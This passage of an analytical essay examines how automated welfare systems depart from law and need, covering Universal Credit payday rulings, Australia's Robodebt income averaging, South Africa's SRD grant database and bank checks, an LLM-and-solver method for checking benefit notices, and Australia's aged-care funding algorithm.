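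The department accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary. It argued that a system for millions of people needs clear rules, and that correcting individual cases by hand would undermine the advantages of automation, including lower costs and quick responses to changes in people's circumstances. Fixing the problem in software would mean rebuilding the calculator, at a cost of at least £7.35 million. Manual corrections would take about an hour and a half of staff time per claimant, carry a higher risk of error, and last only until the claimant changed jobs. Possibly 85,000 people were affected, so correcting every case once would have taken roughly 127,500 hours.

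Rose did not believe the choice was so stark. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, and she could not accept that such a complex program was unable to spot two similar salaries and move one of them. The department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In papers from 2012, officials had also told a minister that the system might be able to flag sudden changes in earnings. Claimants rarely prove irrationality, but all three judges found the refusal to act irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way.

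If the Court of Appeal was right about regulation 54, an officer working by hand would also have had to count both salaries. Lord Justice Underhill said that any workable benefit scheme, with or without computers, may need rules that ignore some differences between people. An official who approved each award might have noticed something odd, but could not lawfully have changed it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Hardship* nevertheless blames a "flawed computer model". Human Rights Watch interviewed a mother of two, whom it calls Janet, after the system counted her pay twice and left her about £1,000 short. She rang the helpline the same day, and the agent told her that the system was working as it should.

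Employers' reports also contributed to the problem. Under HMRC's guidance, employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday were supposed to report the usual payday instead. If they had done so, claimants with a contractual payday on the last day of the month would have avoided the problem, but those whose contracts promised payment on the last working day might not have.

### The rule change

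The department did not appeal further. From 16 November 2020, a new version of regulation 61 let it move a monthly payment into a different assessment period, so that each period would normally contain one salary payment. The department estimated that the problem affected less than 1 per cent of working claimants.

The department had designed the calculation to run without staff. But officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee, which examines draft benefit regulations, that staff would at first make the adjustments by hand (*Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020*, 2020). The department would ask new claimants how often their employers paid them, and it was developing alerts to warn staff of likely double paydays. In some cases it would still rely on claimants to report the problem.

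In its memorandum, the department said it expected no significant effect on the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with its warnings in court about cost and staff time. Committee members asked who would be worse off under the change. Officials said that some people might be, as the example with the 1,500 salary suggests, but could not describe this group at the meeting. The new regulation did not apply to earlier months, and the department had no plans to formally review its effects. The committee asked the minister to monitor the effects and publish data.

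### *Pantellerisco* and four-weekly pay

Sharon Pantellerisco's employer paid her every four weeks, so she received thirteen equal payments a year. Eleven of her twelve assessment periods contained one payday, and the other contained two. Officials told the committee that one reason for leaving people on this cycle out of the new rule was that they have earnings to set against the work allowance in every period, but Pantellerisco's problem was with a different part of the calculation.

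The benefit cap limits the total that a household can receive, which for Pantellerisco was £1,666.67 a month. The cap does not apply in any period in which the claimant earns at least as much as someone working 16 hours a week on the minimum wage. Pantellerisco worked exactly those hours at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. The regulations converted this into a monthly threshold of about £569, but she was paid every four weeks, and four weeks' pay came to £525. She therefore fell £44 short in eleven periods out of twelve, and the cap cost her about £490 each time. It would not have applied to someone with the same hours and wage who was paid by the calendar month.

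A High Court judge applied the reasoning in *Johnson* and ruled in her favour. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision in October 2021, in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, wrote the judgment. He thought the earlier claimants' problem was a quirk of banking, which the department could fix by treating a salary as arriving on its usual day. To help Pantellerisco, the department would have to count money she had earned but not yet received, or go back to testing hours instead of earnings, and either change would depart from a basic choice in the scheme. The department had given evidence that counting unpaid earnings could make awards less reliable, and Underhill held that it was for ministers to weigh this risk. He hoped they would find a solution.

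This is a reasonable legal distinction, but it doesn't reflect how badly people were affected. Pantellerisco was losing around £5,400 a year, roughly eleven times as much as Johnson. The ruling also makes *Johnson* a weaker precedent than it first seemed. Privacy International, a campaign group, had taken that case to show that a government can't use the complexity of a program or the cost of repairing it as an excuse. After *Pantellerisco*, this seems true only where the repair doesn't change the main principles of the benefit. Underhill said that the difficulty of changing the software was not the real reason the government won.

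### How law and code come apart

The two cases concern regulations that a program applied more or less as written. In other cases the program itself departs from the law.

One cause is ambiguity. A program needs a single meaning for every phrase, so somebody has to choose one before any court has ruled. Policy officials chose the meaning of "based on" in regulation 54. When the legislation or policy staff's instructions are vague, a programmer may make the choice, perhaps without realising that there was a legal question. When officers disagree about a vague rule, the question can reach a manager or a tribunal, but a program applies the same reading to every case, which makes a doubtful reading look settled.

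Software can also leave out a legal exception, as Universal Credit's online system did with early claims. Rare exceptions are especially easy to leave out because each one takes time to build and test and helps few people. The law may also change while the program stays the same, as happened with the Australian jobseeker penalties that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined.

Code and law can also agree because officials wrote the law to suit the code. Working Tax Credit, one of the benefits that Universal Credit replaced, had a threshold based on hours worked. For the benefit cap in Universal Credit, the department chose a threshold based on earnings, partly because the payroll feed allowed an automatic calculation and the new system was not designed to collect hours. This may still be reasonable policy, since an earnings test saves claimants from having to prove their hours and lets those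 with higher hourly pay meet the threshold with fewer hours. But it also produced Pantellerisco's £44 shortfall. Griffiths argues more generally that rigid features of the software may restrict the options for reforming Universal Credit. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's article on *Johnson*, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and "the realities of claimants' lives".

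The broadest evidence on such failures comes from the United States. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets, the official records of lawsuits. In each case, people contested a decision about disability, unemployment or food benefits that an algorithm had helped to make. She traced departures from the law to flawed data, problematic design choices and inherent limits of the systems, and concluded that these are problems of governance as well as technology. *Johnson* would fit best under design choices, and an employer's wrong payroll report under flawed data.

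The study shows how systems fail, but it can't show how often. People sue when the harm is large and they can find a lawyer, so a program that underpays thousands of households by a few dollars might never appear in court records, and systems that work well wouldn't either.

### Checking the law with language models and logic

Some researchers hope to find mismatches between law and decisions automatically. They translate the law into formal logic, and a program called a solver then checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. Translating by hand is slow, and experts have to repeat the work whenever the law changes. Recent projects therefore use a large language model for the translation and still use the solver for the checking.

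Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried turning benefit law into a calculation for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefit, it must send a notice explaining why. The researchers tested whether those explanations made legal sense, but did not test whether the benefit amounts were right.

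The researchers used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn each provision of the state's rulebook into a logical statement with a reference to its source. One statement is that a household is not eligible if its gross income is above the limit for its size. The model then translated the county's explanation in the same way, and the researchers added the facts of the case. In one example, a county had ended the benefit of a person living alone in San Diego because their income was too high. The person's income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the solver found the explanation consistent with the law.

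The test used 50 cases from the state's published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. To create faulty examples, the researchers reversed the outcome of each case and kept the explanation. In the reversed version, for instance, the San Diego resident qualified for the benefit because their income was too high. Across the 100 versions, the system told consistent from inconsistent explanations with 97.7 per cent accuracy. It made no mistakes in four of the categories and scored 90 per cent on student status.

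It did less well at naming the legal provision that a faulty explanation had violated. Its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the system misses the right provision or names wrong ones, ranged from 0.83 for citizenship down to 0.51 for income. Its answers consistently included the right provision, so the low scores probably come from naming wrong ones as well. A claimant's adviser could still find such a list useful, but would have to work out which provision had been violated.

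The high accuracy figure needs some caution because the reversed cases contained obvious contradictions, such as an approval on the grounds of excess income. Mistakes in real notices are more likely to be subtle, such as counting a lodger's wages or forgetting a deduction, and the reversed cases did not test for these. Each test case also depended on a single provision. The same model translated both the law and the explanation, so it could mistranslate both in the same way, and the solver would then find no conflict. Newer models would probably translate better, but only a test with realistic mistakes would show whether the method catches them.

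Even so, the method could help an agency check its notices before sending them. It examines only the stated reasons, so it can be used whether the original decision came from an officer, a rules-based program or a learned model. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also mention Rules as Code, a movement whose supporters want governments to write new laws as executable code while drafting them. If the drafters of regulation 54 had written it as code and tested it on a few years of real paydays, they might well have found the problem before any claimant did.

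*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that one Dutch city's welfare office uses to apply the written rules on welfare eligibility. Legal experts check the encoded rules, and caseworkers use the tool's result as advice before making their own decisions, so Avola is not an automated welfare system as defined here. The city's public register of algorithms lists the legal articles that the tool implements.

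The researchers asked eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the whole arrangement worked. They identified risks that readers could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusals and people being unable to contest them. The study did not measure how often Avola is wrong, but it suggests that publishing which laws a program implements is not enough for outsiders to judge how well it works in practice.

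### Correcting the code once for everyone

Supporters of automation can accept most of these problems and still prefer code to officers. They argue that people can inspect a program, and that once somebody finds a mistake, one correction fixes it for everyone. A misunderstanding shared by some officers in some offices is much harder to find, and the agency has to retrain people to correct it. The campaign group medConfidential (2020) made part of this argument against the DWP, pointing out that people had designed the department's algorithms, so people could change them.

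*Johnson* partly supports the argument. The program treated the same dates the same way every time, so the claimants could show month by month what had gone wrong and the judges could predict when it would happen again. Such a pattern would have been much harder to prove from the decisions of hundreds of officers. A single new regulation then covered claimants across Great Britain, including people who had never heard of the case.

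The public can inspect a program only if the agency lets them. Human Rights Watch asked the DWP in March 2020 for more information about how it automated the calculation, and had received no reply when it published its report. The *Johnson* claimants could find the problem without the code by comparing their payslips with their awards. A mistake that affected every month equally would be much harder to find, because no sudden drop would make anyone suspicious.

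The correction was also slow. The claimants started their cases in April 2018, and the new rule took effect 31 months later. Until then, the program kept making the same deduction from everyone with the combination of dates that triggered it. Under the new rule, staff made the adjustments by hand rather than through a single change to the code.

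## Using records in place of a claimant's own account

Many benefit programs take their facts from records that others made for another purpose, such as tax files, payrolls and bank statements. Even with the right formula, this works only if the records measure what the benefit rule depends on, for the right person and period.

A record can fail this test even when nobody made a mistake in compiling it. Sometimes the agency uses a proxy, measuring one thing because the thing in the rule is harder to observe, as when it counts bank deposits in place of income. In a time mismatch, the record covers a different period from the rule. A woman who lost her job in spring may still be on a list of employed people in autumn. In an identity mismatch, the record describes somebody else, or several people at once, as with a bank account that two brothers share.

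In data matching, agencies look for differences between a claimant's details and records held by others. A difference alone does not show what caused it, so someone still has to find out. Australia's government largely skipped that step in its Robodebt scheme, as did South Africa's with its Social Relief of Distress grant.

### What Robodebt removed

Australian officials were matching benefit claims with tax data well before Robodebt. Compliance officers reviewed by hand about 20,000 files a year in which the figures differed, according to the Royal Commission's account in a law blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The officers contacted the person, examined the file and could use legal powers to get pay details from employers before deciding whether the person owed anything.

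The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, began replacing this process in 2015. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, an association of self-employed people, listed five significant differences from the old practice. The biggest was that tax data became the primary evidence of earnings. The department could now raise a debt from the data even if neither the employer nor the benefit recipient had confirmed them. Officers stopped checking with employers. The department sent recipients an income figure with a period of work, which might be wrong, and left them to supply details that contradicted it. Those who didn't faced an automatic debt and potentially a 10 per cent penalty.

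The tax record gave a total for a long period, usually a year, whereas the benefit amount depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The program used income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time and treated any shortfall in the reports as a possible overpayment.

### An overpayment that never happened

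Suppose a man earns 2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other thirteen. While on benefit, he correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His tax record shows 26,000 for the year. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 for each, including the thirteen in which he had no pay.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. For example, a hypothetical benefit might pay 700 a fortnight, reduced by 50 for every 100 earned above 200.

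| | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 0 | 700 | 9,100 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 300 | 3,900 |

The agency correctly paid him 9,100. The averaged figures imply he was due only 3,900, so the program calculates an overpayment of 5,200, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to 5,720. The tax record and the arithmetic are accurate, but annual income is a bad proxy for fortnightly income, and he was claiming for only half of the year the record covers.

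Averaging works if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. If earnings vary, it can overstate or understate the benefit a person is owed. For example, a woman who is on the same benefit all year might earn 400 in half of her fortnights and nothing in the rest. She should lose 100 in each fortnight she works, or 1,300 over the year. Her average is 200, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so under averaging the agency would appear to owe her 1,300. Robodebt was meant to recover overpayments, so the errors that led to demands were like the one in the man's case.

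Uneven earnings are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

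### Who had to disprove the debt

The man in the example could show that he didn't owe the debt by entering what he earned in each fortnight. With those figures, the program could assess debts correctly, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in a 2017 report covered in The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). The Ombudsman also found that the agency knew averaging was risky and did little about it.

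It is reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, since they have a duty to report their earnings and they know where they worked. Robodebt changed what happened when they didn't answer, or answered without proof. Under the old process, an officer who heard nothing from a recipient could ask the employer. Under Robodebt, failing to answer led to a debt, even though the person might have moved house, fallen ill or thrown away old payslips.

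The scheme also left this task to claimants, who were less able to do it than the government. It looked back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so claimants might have to find pay records from casual jobs they had held several years earlier. A compliance officer could require an employer to provide these records, but a claimant could only ask for them. If claimants failed to get them, the government could deduct the debt from their future benefits, seize their tax refunds or take money from their bank accounts.

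Access to evidence seems to matter in disputes about algorithms more generally. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, credit and benefits. People who had at least some access to the evidence behind the decision won 101 of 109 concluded cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this probably reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't prove that access causes success. The finding also concerns evidence held by the organisation that made the decision. Robodebt recipients had the further problem that past employers held much of the evidence they needed.

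### The legal advice and the Cabinet paper

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required using actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser also noted at the time that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

In February 2015 officials told the two responsible ministers that the plan would need a change in legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the paper, agreeing that the departments should work on the change. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly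 from this measure.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes this history from the Royal Commission. He adds that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, had repeatedly rejected averaging as grounds for a debt, but the department continued to use it. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the department stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, three years after the scheme first drew heavy public criticism.

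### The settlements and the Royal Commission

Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led a class action that began the same month. In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on debts calculated by averaging, and the agency later reduced the outstanding ones to zero, according to an Ombudsman's report quoted by barnoldlaw (2021). In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million.

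According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 did owe money, as the department found when it later recalculated their debts without averaging. The claims were still unlawful because the department had no proper way of knowing the sums it demanded.

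The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on income. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the prime minister repeated (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" came to be used, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

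The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or didn't care, and that people suffered as a result. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on what particular officials knew.

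Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They can take a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people from whom the government collected money they didn't owe, even if it has since repaid them. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them loss. The settlement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)) to keep recipients from losing part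 of their payments to tax or benefit income tests (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion it was meant to save.

### South Africa's checks on the poorest applicants

In South Africa, the government used records to decide who was eligible for a benefit. It created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people aged 18 to 59 who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. The grant now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. To qualify, a person must have less than R624 a month in "income or financial support".

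Applicants declare their means online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks these declarations against government databases, including those of the tax office, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also checks the applicant's bank account every month. The program looks for a name on a list and compares deposits with a fixed threshold. The court record contains no evidence that it uses machine learning.

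The databases are often out of date. A former student might still be on the student aid list long after the money stopped, and SASSA would refuse her without finding out why her name was there. A 2021 report by a South African research unit and a Treasury team found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Because people often move in and out of work, the researchers estimated that 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million of 13 million, were wrongly rejected. This is a rough estimate, which they inferred from the age of the data without checking individual cases.

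The bank check has a different fault. It uses deposits as a proxy for income, but not every deposit is income. If an unemployed man receives R700 from his sister to buy medicine for their mother, the program refuses him that month's grant because the deposit is above R624, although he has nothing to live on. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit may also be a loan. Some applicants share an account with relatives, so the check can count another person's wages as theirs. The organisations that took the government to court also complained that money passed between household members could count twice.

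This was a deliberate policy rather than a programming mistake. The government argued that "income" and "financial support" covered gifts and one-off payments, and that leaving them out could cost up to R60 billion a year. Total deposits are a fairly good measure if every rand received counts, but a poor one on a narrower reading of the regulations. Counting money that an applicant is holding for someone else is hard to defend on any reading, since the applicant can't live on it.

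An applicant who was rejected because of a bad record had little chance of correcting it. He could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred any evidence he had not provided with his application, so the man with the R700 could not send in a note from his sister. A Robodebt recipient, by contrast, could at least in principle disprove the debt with payslips.

### The High Court ruling and the appeal

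The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025, Judge Twala ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money that benefits the applicant and that the applicant has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the sister's R700 is neither income nor financial support.

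Twala declared both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional and invalid. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it "absurd" to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He noted that SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to allow new evidence on appeal, which the government had already conceded was necessary.

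The judge also found that the government kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. It had budgeted for 10.5 million people while estimating that 18.3 million had incomes low enough to qualify. The Treasury denied that motive and said the checks prevented fraud and waste. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations came in. Those regulations also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, so we can't use the fall to work out how many people the bank check excluded. Still, a government has less reason to correct a wrong record when the error saves it money.

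Twala's remedy goes further than some of his reasons require. Without the checks, SASSA would have only the applicant's declaration and a screening questionnaire under the regulations, so it would again rely on the claimant's own account. The organisations had proposed a milder remedy for the bank check, in which SASSA would report to the court on how it would fix the faults and ignore the results until it had done so.

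The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for SASSA acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said that those people could appeal and have the information corrected (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The other side told the court that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The high failure rate could mean that most appeals had no merit, but if appellants can't submit new evidence, sound ones will fail too.

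The court had not yet ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The government has also put off a planned basic income policy until the court rules.

### Are records more reliable than claimants?

South Africa's Treasury argued that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably as checking bank records. This reflects a common argument that claimants make mistakes and some of them lie, whereas a bank or employer has no stake in the claim. On this view, if the claimant and the record disagree, the agency should set the benefit from the record.

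Claimants do get things wrong. The Robodebt settlement has a category for people whose debts, once recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the sums the government had recovered. Another covers people whose debts came from income details they supplied themselves after receiving a letter. Neither group gets compensation. Beach doesn't give the size of either group, so his judgment doesn't show how common misreporting was.

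Records are accurate about some facts and not others, because organisations tend to maintain only the facts they need. A tax office needs the right total for the year but has little use for the dates of individual shifts. A student aid body needs to know whom to pay this term, but may not be affected if a graduate's name stays on file. Universal Credit's payroll feed has faults even though employers update it every payday.

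The weakest step in the argument is concluding that the claimant is wrong because the records disagree with their report. How much a discrepancy proves depends on how often honest people produce one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people in every 1,000 under-reported their earnings. A check that compared actual fortnightly pay with reported fortnightly pay might flag those 100 and ten others by mistake, so about nine flags in ten would be right. Suppose instead that the check used averaged income, and that 400 of the 900 honest people had uneven earnings that year. It would flag those 400 as well as the 100, and only one flag in five would be right. Under Robodebt, a person could produce a discrepancy simply by reporting uneven earnings correctly.

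Even when a flag is right, the record may not show how much the claimant owes. A woman who forgot to report one shift does owe something, but if the agency averages her annual pay, it will probably demand the wrong amount from her too.

### The case for data matching

Despite the two scandals, data matching has advantages. It spares people from gathering and posting evidence that the state already holds. A day's travel to an office with documents could use up much of a R370 grant. Data matching also finds genuine overpayments, which the public reasonably expects an agency to recover. Twala himself agreed that safeguards against fraud and waste are necessary where public money is involved.

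Officials also can't investigate everyone. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australian compliance officers would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people. South Africa has about 15 million people on its system, including many who don't qualify. Counsel for SASSA told the appeal court that replacing the automated process with humans would cause "administrative paralysis".

These are good reasons to match data, but they don't justify every use of a match. An agency can pay or deduct automatically when the record measures the same thing as the rule, such as the amount of another benefit that the agency pays. When the record is only a proxy, the agency can use it to decide whom to ask, and keep using the claimant's figures until it has better evidence. This would recover less money than Robodebt's designers hoped, because some people who owe money would never answer and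 the agency would have to look for the evidence itself. But the government had to repay much of the money that Robodebt collected.

### Whether human approval would have stopped the failures

The online version of Robodebt, which began in 2016, seems to show clearly why human approval is needed. Davy writes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the debt notices went out without human involvement in individual cases. An official who opened the file of the man in the example might have seen that he claimed benefit only after losing his job, and might have asked for his payslips.

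But Robodebt also had versions with more staff involvement. The 2015 pilot was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is Australia's system for deducting tax from wages), according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink. Averaging was older than the automated scheme, and staff again had a larger role in the scheme's later years, as BTW Media recounts. Staff told to accept averaged income will approve the same false debts, only more slowly. An official's approval would have helped if she had been free to refuse any debt based on averaging alone. The government finally ruled out such debts for everyone in 2019.

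People who had the power to stop the unlawful policy created it. Lawyers warned against averaging, ministers and Cabinet approved the plan, and tribunal members later rejected averaging repeatedly. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending letters to others. Bringing officers back might have reduced the harm by limiting how many debts the department could raise in a year, but it would not have made averaged debts lawful.

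In South Africa, an official could have dealt with many of the database errors by asking applicants whether they were still students or still had the job on file. She could have done much less about the bank check. If her instructions were to count every deposit, the official would have had to refuse the man with his mother's medicine money even after hearing his explanation. Solving that problem required a different definition of income, which Twala supplied.

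Human approval would also be expensive on this scale. Spending five minutes a month on each of the roughly 6.5 million people on the system who don't receive the grant would take about 540,000 hours a month, the work of about 3,600 full-time staff. Having officials review only cases where an applicant disputes the record would cost less, provided that applicants can see which record counted against them and send in evidence.

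## Setting support for individual need by formula

The most important fact for an agency that pays for help at home is how much help a person needs, and the agency can't look that up in bank or employer records. Somebody has to interview an 85-year-old to judge how much help he needs to wash and dress, and whether he is safe alone at night. Under older systems, the interviewer usually had a large say in how much support he got. Australia's aged care system has kept the interview but uses a formula to set the amount. Arkansas made a similar change for disabled people in 2016.

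### Discretion and who ends up with it

Discretion lets an official fit the outcome to a person's circumstances. Suppose two women have equally bad hips, but one lives up three flights of stairs. An assessor with discretion may give her more hours of help. The assessor still has to obey the law, so she can't exceed the programme's maximum or give extra hours to a friend.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in the 1960s that people use the word "discretion" in three senses. An official may need judgment to apply a standard, like a sergeant told to pick his five most experienced men. An official may have the final say, like a referee. Or an official may be bound by no standard, like a sergeant who can pick any five men. Care assessors rarely have that much freedom. They judge how much help someone needs, and in the older systems they often had the final say too. A government can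 take away the final say and still depend on the assessors' judgment of need.

The best-known account of how officials use discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy in practice through their daily decisions. They have too many clients, too little time and instructions that are often vague or contradictory. To cope, they make people wait, sort them into familiar types and concentrate on those they expect to succeed with. On this view, discretion is partly a way of managing the workload in an underfunded service, and its results vary with the worker's habits and prejudices. Lipsky nevertheless thought that much of the work was too complicated to reduce to fixed instructions.

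Bovens and Zouridis traced the history of the Dutch student grant and added two later stages to Lipsky's account. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officers still handle cases but work through a computer's questions and proposals. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides the ordinary cases and most officers disappear. Bovens and Zouridis claimed that discretion then moves to the system's designers, such as the lawyers and programmers who turn the law into code.

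The designer of a formula decides once, for everybody, how many points each circumstance is worth. She might give a bad hip four points and a flight of stairs none, without meeting any of the people the formula will assess. This description fits student grants well because the facts come from registers. It fits care less well because somebody still has to turn a person's circumstances into a set of answers, and whoever does that keeps some discretion.

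### From the interview to a funding class

The Australian government launched Support at Home on 1 November 2025, under a new Aged Care Act. The programme pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing for older people who live in their own homes. Each person gets one of eight funding classes, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year at launch. A digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines the class.

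An assessor starts by interviewing the older person. Officials told a Senate inquiry that this can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs, and that about 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor can also use up to 11 clinical instruments in the questionnaire, which are standard tests and sets of questions about problems such as poor mobility, memory loss, incontinence and depression. Assessors use many of these only if the person meets certain criteria.

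She then runs the algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes its three layers in briefing papers released under freedom of information law. The algorithm starts with what the person can and can't do. It then accounts for how well their current help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make the person's case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help.

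A single answer can change a person's class, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a man gets 30 points because he struggles to wash and walk, and 10 more because nobody helps him with either. His diabetes adds 4 points and his poor memory adds 7. His total is 51, which puts him in class 5 if that class starts at 50 points. If he hides his memory trouble during a phone call, he gets 44 points and class 4. If the assessor types into a free-text box that he has twice left the gas on, his total stays the same because the algorithm ignores free text.

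Officials defended the free-text boxes at the inquiry. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, said they help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out the services the person might use. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked how important the boxes could be if they did not affect the level of care or priority. A separate algorithm sets each person's priority for funding.

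The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. The national audit office (ANAO) also calls the algorithm rules-based in its *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. That description fits the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out. The third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights are estimated statistically from data. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used assessment answers to score how much support people would need, so the weights may well be a kind of average of expert opinion. The equations don't change with each new case, but legislators did not write every number in the formula.

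### What the delegate decides

After the algorithm produces a class, it is approved by an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide. The Act requires the delegate to follow criteria in the Rules. According to the department's talking points, those criteria do not allow the delegate to choose an ongoing class different from the algorithm's.

Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Atkinson called them "a point of check and balance" who make sure that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. She said the decision is "to run the algorithm" and to say that the answers accurately represent the person. That might narrowly satisfy the majority in *Pintarich*, who held that a decision needs a mental process, but the delegate's mental process concerns the inputs to the algorithm.

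A delegate who finds a wrong answer can act on it, and for 42 days after a decision she can ask for an error to be corrected. But if she agrees with every answer, she must approve the class even if she thinks it is too low. Human approval, as defined earlier, requires a person to look at the case and have the power to change the result. Support at Home is therefore an automated welfare system, even when a trained assessor has spent three hours in the claimant's home.

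The software still has an override function, which assessors may use to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a move to a residential home. The department told them not to use it to move someone from one class to another, such as from class 3 to class 4. It planned to monitor overrides and contact organisations whose staff used the function in other ways, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Restoring the assessors' power would therefore require new rules much more than new software.

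### How assessors lost the override

The department started work on prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. HelloCare reported that official guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust a result. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had already decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove that power. The change took effect with the new Act in November 2025.

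Some of the people who worked on the tool had expected a different system. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who was in its design working group, felt that the final system fundamentally betrayed the group's aims, according to HelloCare (2026). Her account fits Bovens and Zouridis's claim with one correction. Assessors did lose their discretion, but the working group didn't gain all of it, because ministers preparing a budget made the most important design choice.

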